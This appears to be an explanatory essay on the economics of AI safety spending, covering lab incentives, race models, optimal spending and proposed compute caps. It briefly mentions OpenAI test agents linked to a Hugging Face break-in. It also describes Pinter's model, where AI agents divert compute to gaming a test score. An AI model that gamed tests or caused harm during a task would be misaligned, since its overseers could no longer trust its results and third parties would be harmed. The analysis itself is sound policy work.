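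Customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. Someone who uses a model to write emails gains nothing from safeguards that stop another user from attacking a hospital, and may find them annoying. The risk of a damaged reputation also deters a lab only if people can find out that the lab is to blame. Before OpenAI linked its test agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the attack could not damage the company's reputation.

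Courts can deal with harm to strangers by making the lab pay for it. If a lab had to fully compensate everyone it harmed, e would be zero and the lab would choose as much security as the planner. But a lab can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. In Choi's terms e is 99, even though the law holds the lab fully responsible. Liability therefore works much better for harms the lab can pay for, such as a hacked hospital, than for catastrophes.

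*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much firms would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. One company trains a language model and sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money but don't directly cost the provider anything.

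Competition generally leads the agencies to aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains these customers, but for the industry they only move from one agency to another. With three agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in costs is worth 1.67 times as much to an agency as to the industry. If doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, the agencies aim for about 29% more training than the industry would choose.

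Industry profit is a low standard because it leaves out customers' gains. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds what customers gain from better and cheaper services. By this measure, the same three agencies train about 9% too little, and agencies would train too much only if there were at least eight of them. If their services were nearly identical (0.9 on the scale), three agencies would be enough for them to train too much. But market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so even agencies that train too much by this measure may be training too little.

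The provider has weaker incentives because safety earns it money only through higher fees, and it has to share the gain with the agencies. Suppose it gets half of the gain, and quadrupling its safety training only doubles the agencies' benefit. Then, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

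An AI lab that sells access to its models is in the provider's position, so the discouraging result applies to the lab and the encouraging one to its customers. Labs also sell chatbots directly to the public, where they are more like the travel agencies.

Tsoy's results arise because accidents are costly to the businesses that use the model. The analysis covers frequent, fairly small errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether real customers pay more for safer models. OpenAI's decision not to pass on the cost of its new monitoring could mean that customers won't pay for it, but a company apologising for an accident might not want to raise its prices even if they would.

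### Racing to be first

Competition can also reduce safety if being first is worth a lot and safety takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

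Suppose two teams each have a capability that could be anything from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. Each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and the value of a win equals the probability that its AI works. The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 0.5. So each team cuts its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

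With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Safety then falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. No team gains from these cuts, because all the teams make them and each is as likely to win as if all had chosen full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team dislikes a rival's success. It is 1 if the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

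| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every row of the table. Labs could reduce enmity by owning shares in one another or agreeing to share the winnings. In every column, the race is safest when teams lack information about capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Real labs weaken this protection by regularly publishing their models' test scores.

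The model depends on a strict trade-off, in which each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and on a single race that only one team can win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, makes a weaker assumption, under which responsible development may speed a company up as long as other investments would speed it up more. Even then, they argue, competition could lead companies to cut spending on responsible development until winning the race was barely worth it.

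In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed, so the whole industry becomes faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the firms in the model race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

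An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that a firm gains 100 if it wins and loses 200 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part, and that the other firms' race already carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. A firm that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins, the risk rises to 41%, but it has a one in four chance of the prize if no catastrophe occurs, so it expects to lose about 67 and is better off joining. Yet even a firm that was certain to win the race would expect to lose 23, whereas no firm would lose anything if none of them raced.

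According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that slowed everyone down could make their companies better off. In this model, a firm that could convincingly commit to going slower would also lead its rivals to slow down.

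Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk if there are few firms and raises it if there are many. The fast growth of labs' budgets could therefore raise or lower the risk.

More competitors don't always make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and each becomes less reckless as more join. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI paper, so the disagreement reflects different assumptions rather than a dispute between researchers. Someone who wants to merge labs for safety would need to know which assumptions fit those labs better.

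### How much of the race is about the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the several reasons a lab in a race has to hurry. In the paper's model, three labs each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The earlier a lab reaches the end of the takeoff, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value.

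Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the risk for a lab to accept the delay. The table lists this minimum reduction in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when the risk is small.

| Reason to hurry | Cut in risk needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| Discounting: the lab prefers money sooner | 0.25 |
| External harm: the lab bears only a third of the risk its speed adds | 0.50 |
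| The contest: a later lab is less likely to win the prize | 7.50 |
| Total | 8.25 |

If the labs chose a single research share together, they would accept a month's delay to cut the risk by just 0.25 points, because delaying them all equally doesn't change who wins and together they bear all the risk.

A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the contest, which reduces its expected payoff by about 2.5%. Because the lab bears only a third of the risk, the delay has to cut risk by three times as much, or 7.5 points, to be worthwhile for the lab. The contest seems to explain nearly all of the difference between the lab's choice and society's, but part of the 7.5 points comes from harm that falls on others, so the contest's importance depends on which reason Gan removes first.

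| | Research share of compute | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without external harm | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after external harm has been removed closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

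These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates for any real lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set how much labs care about the prize at the value that makes them put 50% of their compute into research, rather than measuring it. The contest's large role follows partly from that choice, because discounting and external harm can't explain such a fast race in this model. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%.

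External harm here means harm to the other labs, and the common rule is best for the labs rather than for society. It leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe, which are a reason to go even slower, and the public's gains from better AI, which are a reason to go faster.

In the model, one lab also can't lower the risk much alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut their research shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the rule would bring if all three followed it.

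A minimum safety budget has a similar weakness. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk still falls, to about 54%, but faster research cancels part of the benefit of the extra safety work. Labs abandon their customers more easily in this model than they would in reality because revenue from customers doesn't count towards a lab's payoff.

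Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but that each lab would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

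Gan finds that immediate publication of every lab's capability findings would stop the race without limiting research. No lab could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, a lab could delay publication or keep its best results secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever it did publish.

### When firms slow down by themselves

Self-interested firms may also slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed, or keep pace with safety and avoid that risk.

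Suppose that capability can advance by one unit per period and safety by half a unit, and that each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 per period, half the difference between 2 and 1. A firm that keeps pace with safety while its rival races gives up growth of 1 per period, half of 2. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, 0.5 and 1 are the boundaries between the possible outcomes.

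| Rate of disaster per period | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Keep pace with safety, since racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle range, what each firm expects the other to do matters most. Both would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead. A public promise or a meeting could help, because it might change what the firms expect without changing their profits. Below 0.5, a promise would be useless, because each firm would do better to break it.

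Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the two dividing lines would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the leader is already far ahead of safety, waiting takes too long, and the leader may keep racing even where the two firms could otherwise have agreed to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay between one firm's progress and its rival's reaction is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten this delay.

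This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest. But their teams choose a level of safety once and can't react afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. If firms can react, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Labs release new models every few months and can change their plans in between, so the case where firms can react is probably closer to reality.

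The result depends on the disaster ruining the firms themselves. Firms in this model care only about profit, so they have no reason to hold back over dangers that hurt only outsiders. They also don't pay for safety research, which advances at the same rate whatever they do. The model therefore explains why labs might slow their capability research, but not why they would spend more on safety.

### Could there be too little AI?

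Markets can also supply too little AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which companies give work to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines its company's profits with a score that the company doesn't value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The risk of an economy-wide loss rises as agents divert more computing capacity to raising that score.

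In an economy with only one industry, companies may invest too much in AI because each treats the economy-wide risk as given, although their agents together determine it. Under Pinter's conditions, people would be better off if every company cut its AI capacity slightly.

The opposite can happen with two industries. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people need both. More AI in the device industry produces more devices but also diverts more capacity there. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and useful work in the software industry becomes more profitable. The software agents, which partly pursue profit, then divert less. In Pinter's example, this decrease is larger than the increase in the device industry, so total diversion falls, and the economy had too little AI in the device industry to begin with.

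Pinter constructed this case to show that such a result is possible, and the result disappears if people can easily replace one product with the other. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every external cost calls for less AI everywhere. In the same example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other.

More safety spending doesn't automatically improve welfare. If companies spend more on checking their agents without changing their AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents have more reason to divert capacity. Welfare can improve if all companies move a little money from AI capacity to checking at the same time, which is a change of mix in the sense of allocative efficiency.

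A simpler argument in the labs' favour is that they don't capture the full value of capability either. If a model saves a customer ten hours of work and the customer pays what one hour is worth, the customer keeps most of the benefit. In the original worked example, the lab counted all the value of capability but only half the value of safety. If it counted half of each, it would spend 20% of its compute on safety, which is society's best mix. If it counted half the value of safety but only a third of the value of capability, it would spend 36%, which is more than is best for society.

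A lab's safety share is too low if the lab undercounts the value of safety by more than it undercounts the value of capability, so external costs alone don't prove that the share is too low. Racing makes a low share more likely. A slightly better model may win a lab $10 billion of business from a rival while being worth only $1 billion more to customers than the rival's model. The lab then values the improvement at more than it is worth to society.

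### What people and labs do under pressure

The best experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants played a game where they raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain these choices. The result fits the idea that people take risks to catch up, although a lab has more time to think and much more to lose than a volunteer in an experiment.

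Real labs have shown some restraint. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable AI models. Several companies added safeguards to new AI models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most of these efforts were voluntary, so a lab may spend something on safety even when no law requires it. All the theoretical models above allow for such spending, but it may still be less than society would choose.

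OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a more direct test of whether one lab's restraint spreads. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down in the same way. A race would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that its own systems didn't have OpenAI's problems. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Companies that wanted to slow down but feared being the only ones to do it would make statements like these, but such statements are also easy to make.

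A lab might have a small safety budget because it ignores harm to others, fears falling behind its rivals, or believes the danger is small. The reason can't be inferred from the budget alone, but it affects which remedy would work. Liability would help if the lab ignores harm to others, a rule that applies to all labs would help if it fears its rivals, and better evaluation would help if it believes the danger is small.

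Regular reports on how labs use their compute could help tell these cases apart. If a lab cuts its safety share each time a competitor releases a better model, and restores it after regaining the lead, fear of rivals is probably the main reason. A lab that simply ignores harm to outsiders would have no reason to tie its safety share so closely to competitors' releases.

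## What mix would a social planner choose?

A social planner would probably give up much more for AI safety than labs do now, but the best amount depends on risks that nobody has measured. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what share of national income is worth giving up to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Gan takes the size of the sacrifice as given and asks whether a lab should get its extra safety compute by cutting what it uses to serve customers or what it uses for capability research.

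### What a lower risk of death is worth

U.S. government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

By this standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. But people could spread the cost over many years, since the $100,000 protects the rest of their lives. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He adds that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

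In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The risk arrives once, after ten years in the baseline case, and either kills everyone or passes. People should spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth as much to them as another dollar of consumption.

The baseline assumes a 1% risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. If society spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, then

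risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*).

Spending 10% of GDP a year therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending 20% a year lowers it to 0.625%, so the second 10% reduces the risk by half as much as the first.

The published results, from the March 2025 version, run from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP a year.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
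| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
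| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending raises the best amount at first and then lowers it, because a smaller sum does most of the job.

The last row extends the model to modest altruism. The baseline counts only people already alive. The extension adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old. That triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the best level of spending. Whose interests to count is a moral choice that the model takes as given.

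Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, or 18.4% with modest altruism. Without altruism, it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Summaries of the paper often give lower figures. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In the paper, optimal spending reaches 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and falls below it in the rest.

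### Do the numbers add up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the argument's starting point, that removing a 1% risk entirely is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year, about $134,000 each over the decade, and remove only a third of the risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

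The formula seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, the published 15.8% is the best spending for a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and the published 8.3% is the best for a risk of 5%.

The corrected formula still supports large spending if the risk is large enough. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a risk of 1%, though, the formula gives spending of zero if people care only about those alive today, and about 5% of GDP if they are modestly altruistic.

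The zero result depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much the first dollars reduce risk. In the baseline, spending 1% of GDP for one year, about $310 billion, lowers the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points. That is about $850 a person, so at $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0085 percentage points. It is also over a thousand times what Anthropic spends on safety compute, which is roughly estimated at $250 million a year. If the most useful safety projects are funded first, a few hundred billion dollars could easily be worth spending, even with a total risk of 1%.

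"Spending" here also includes more than research budgets. Most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost output, and the benefits that society gives up by developing AI more slowly would count as spending in the same way. The percentages of GDP are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 6% of research compute, but they do support Jones's remark, quoted by Gilson, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

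### How Gan's lab divides its compute

Gan models one lab under a regulator who wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The lab starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If these shares never change, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts.

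Capability research has diminishing returns to compute. Its speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving its share of compute slows it to about 71% of its former speed. The 18-month period then lasts about four months longer. Growth in the lab's total compute during this period limits the delay.

Safety research builds up knowledge that cuts every later risk by the same proportion. Half of this learning needs no extra compute, because a lab learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

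The danger also has two parts, the risk from each month with a powerful model and the risk from each step to a stronger one. Slower research adds months of exposure without removing any steps, but it gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each step. With Gan's baseline numbers, this benefit outweighs the extra exposure.

The regulator may reduce the value of the services customers would otherwise get during the 18 months by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth. It also may not delay any stage of progress by more than a year, a limit that represents the possibility of a rival overtaking the lab.

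Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the lab carries on as it is. With constant shares and no cut in capability research, customers can give up enough to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability to 58%.

Better timing lowers the probability to 51% with the same loss to customers. Safety's share of compute starts at more than a third and falls to 5% by the time the lab is halfway to the final level of capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, and customers lose less at the start because models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with. A simple rule achieves most of this gain and lowers the probability to 52%. The lab gives safety 26% of compute until it is 30% of the way to the final level, then returns to the original split.

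If the starting probability is 25% instead, the well-timed plan lowers it to 14%.

None of these percentages is an estimate of real risk, because the 75% and the 18 months again come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The example also gives a probability of 40% under rules that require a safety case (an argument that an AI system is safe enough). Gan chose to treat that 40% as the effect of a year's pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall to 51% mostly follows from those assumptions. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the lab reaches the final level. In a version where it continues, a constant rule with the same sacrifice from customers leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

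### Customers or capability research?

Moving compute to safety from capability research reduces risk more than moving it from customers, but customers can also lose more. The table compares the effects of moving one extra percentage point of compute to safety from each source, starting from the plan with a constant safety share of 14.8%. Each column is scaled so that the effect of taking the point from customers equals 1.

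| Where the compute comes from | Reduction in risk | Cost to customers | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the compute it later frees | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Capability research, if customers could use none of it | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

When research slows, customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees up when it finishes. If customers can use that compute, their share jumps to 95% when the research ends, so they lose much more from a delay than they would if they couldn't use it.

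The regulator should take safety compute from customers if they will be able to use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after capability research ends, and from capability research if they will be able to use less. At exactly 63.5%, the two sources are equally good.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, a small cut hardly slows it, so taking safety compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the rest includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share may be below 64%. OpenAI's research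 share was about half in 2025.

The value of AI services matters even more. In the baseline, four times as much service is worth twice as much to customers. If it were worth only 1.4 times as much, taking the compute from research would always sacrifice less value. If it were worth 2.8 times as much, taking it from customers would sacrifice less in both rows of the table. Gan acknowledges that this is a choice about how to value services. Short-run data on how buyers respond to prices suggest that the value of extra services falls quickly as supply grows, which favours taking the compute from research.

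A bigger sacrifice also shifts the burden to capability research, because customers who have already lost most of their compute place a high value on the rest. Once the regulator may take more than about 30% of the value of customers' services, adding safety compute by cutting capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything the research would later free.

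### Choosing a rule in advance

A regulator may have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. To study this problem, Gan tests 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive or its lessons stop applying to stronger models. In others, the danger continues after capability research ends, or safety research also advances capability.

Fixed shares do almost as well as informed ones in the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability. The probability of catastrophe is at most 0.28 points higher than with the best constant shares for that version. This is because the cost to customers doesn't depend on how well safety research works. The regulator therefore knows in advance which rules are affordable, and the best of them is nearly the same in every version.

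When safety research also advances capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even with the modest sacrifice of 11.5%. Customers get better models sooner than the regulator expected, so they could have accepted more safety research. Knowing in advance whether these spillovers exist would remove the gap, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. A regulator therefore has reason to find out which safety projects also improve models.

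### Combining the two calculations

The 11.5% sacrifice is an input to the model, and the model doesn't show whether it is the right size. The value of a statistical life gives a rough check. If the services labs sell are worth 5% of GDP (an invented figure), giving up two months of them costs about 0.9% of one year's GDP, or roughly $730 a person. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers the probability of everyone's death by at least 0.007 percentage points.

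In Gan's model, the same sacrifice roughly halves small risks, for example from 5% to 2.6%. The sacrifice would then be worthwhile if the risk without it were above about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. Even people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely might put the risk higher than that.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed productivity of safety research. If the extra compute reduced risk by only a hundredth as much as assumed, the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if the starting risk were at least about 1.5%. The best mix therefore depends much more on whether extra safety work reduces risk than on how much customers value two months of AI services.

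### Proposed shares and caps

People have proposed specific shares without such a calculation. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied that to its research compute, safety's share would rise from 6% to 33% and capability research's share would fall from 94% to 67%. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would slow by about 14% with the same amount of labour.

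*How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), goes much further. One of its options would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety compute. Auditors would then only have to check that the work had been published, and if a lab disguised capability research as safety research, its rivals would be able to read it.

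As a later option, the same proposal includes a limit on risk itself, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. That is about as much risk in one month as *How Much Should We Spend* assumes over ten years in its baseline. A lab that stayed just under the limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe.

In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for more time but did not say what share of work should go to safety. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used that time for alignment research. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Under his plan, labs would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic countries would coordinate on standards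 and speed limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November follow-up, outlines possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait.

Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capability research of 15% of a lab's compute, starting in January 2027. They expect a burst of progress, or "intelligence explosion", once AI takes over AI research, and they roughly estimate that the cap would delay it by a year.

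| Proposal | Capability research | Safety research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and others, 2024 | At most two thirds of research budgets | At least a third of research budgets, including ethical use | Not covered |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | At most 5% of compute | At least 25% | At least 70% |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | At most 15% of compute | No minimum | No minimum |
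| Gan's simple rule | 50% of compute | 26%, later 5% | 24%, later 45% |

A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that has slowed down, capability research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points. Customers gain about 32 points, and safety research and safeguard classifiers gain about 7 each (the totals differ because the published shares are rounded). Gan's customers give up compute for safety research, whereas these customers end up with more than twice as much as before.

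Gan's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of how long a cap would delay progress. If capability research falls from 64% of compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, to 15%, 18 months of research takes about nine months longer. This is close to their estimate of a year, but the two calculations aren't independent, since the 18-month figure also comes from the AI Futures Project.

Tadepalli argues that the case for rules restricting research compute is stronger if that compute explains much of the recent acceleration. His formula implies that the same cut would slow software progress to about 52% of its former speed.

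Waiting periods would achieve less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates and warns that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

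Postponing a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the lab's research would continue. The publicized length of a delay can therefore greatly overstate the slowdown.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think combining a cap with a waiting period would be best, though they slightly prefer the cap if they have to choose one. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period has more of its effect later.

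Dean and Larsen don't think a year's delay would be enough. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail of their plan. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and he opposes stopping development. A planner who shared Amodei's optimism about alignment would accept a much shorter delay than one who shared Lifland's doubts.

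### What would delay cost?

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, slowing AI down will lead to some deaths, and a planner has to count those too.

In slides from November, Jones (2025) shows how large this loss could be by asking what one-time risk of killing everyone people would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. People who are fairly tolerant of risk would accept 33%, while those for whom extra wealth adds little to an already comfortable life would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even this more cautious group would accept a risk of about 25%, because death from AI is no worse than death from cancer to someone who cares only about their own survival.

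A similar comparison works for a one-year delay. Roughly 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI would halve that, postponing it by a year raises each person's risk of death by an average of 0.45 percentage points. The delay is worth it for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least as much. If the total risk of catastrophe is 1%, the delay would have to remove nearly half of it. Gan's baseline assumes that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction almost 80 times the added risk of death from waiting.

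This overstates the loss in one respect, because most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe. AI also probably wouldn't halve death rates as soon as it was ready. Slower capability research doesn't have to mean less medical research. If customers got the freed compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, drug companies and hospitals could make much more use of existing models.

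Lost income matters as well. If AI adds three percentage points to annual economic growth and a slowdown postpones this by a year, output is about 3% lower than it would have been for as long as the faster growth lasts. Over ten years the loss comes to about $25,000 a person, roughly the value of avoiding a 0.25% risk of death.

Delay could also let a less careful rival take the lead, which Amodei gives as a reason not to stop. Parrack thinks the United States can risk going slower because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. Gan's one-year limit on delays is a crude way to allow for the danger of a rival taking the lead, since the model doesn't include the rival's choices.

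### Could safety researchers use the money?

A sudden shift of resources might improve safety only a little, because experienced researchers are much scarcer than money. If each safety researcher cost $1 million a year including compute (a made-up figure), 1% of American GDP would pay for 310,000 of them. The leading machine-learning conferences have accepted 999 safety papers so far in 2026, so the field would have to become far larger before it could spend that much.

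More compute can't fully replace people. If safety research follows the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, tripling its compute with the same staff would raise its output by 64%, whereas tripling both would triple output. AI systems that can do safety research would ease the shortage of researchers, though people would still have to check their work.

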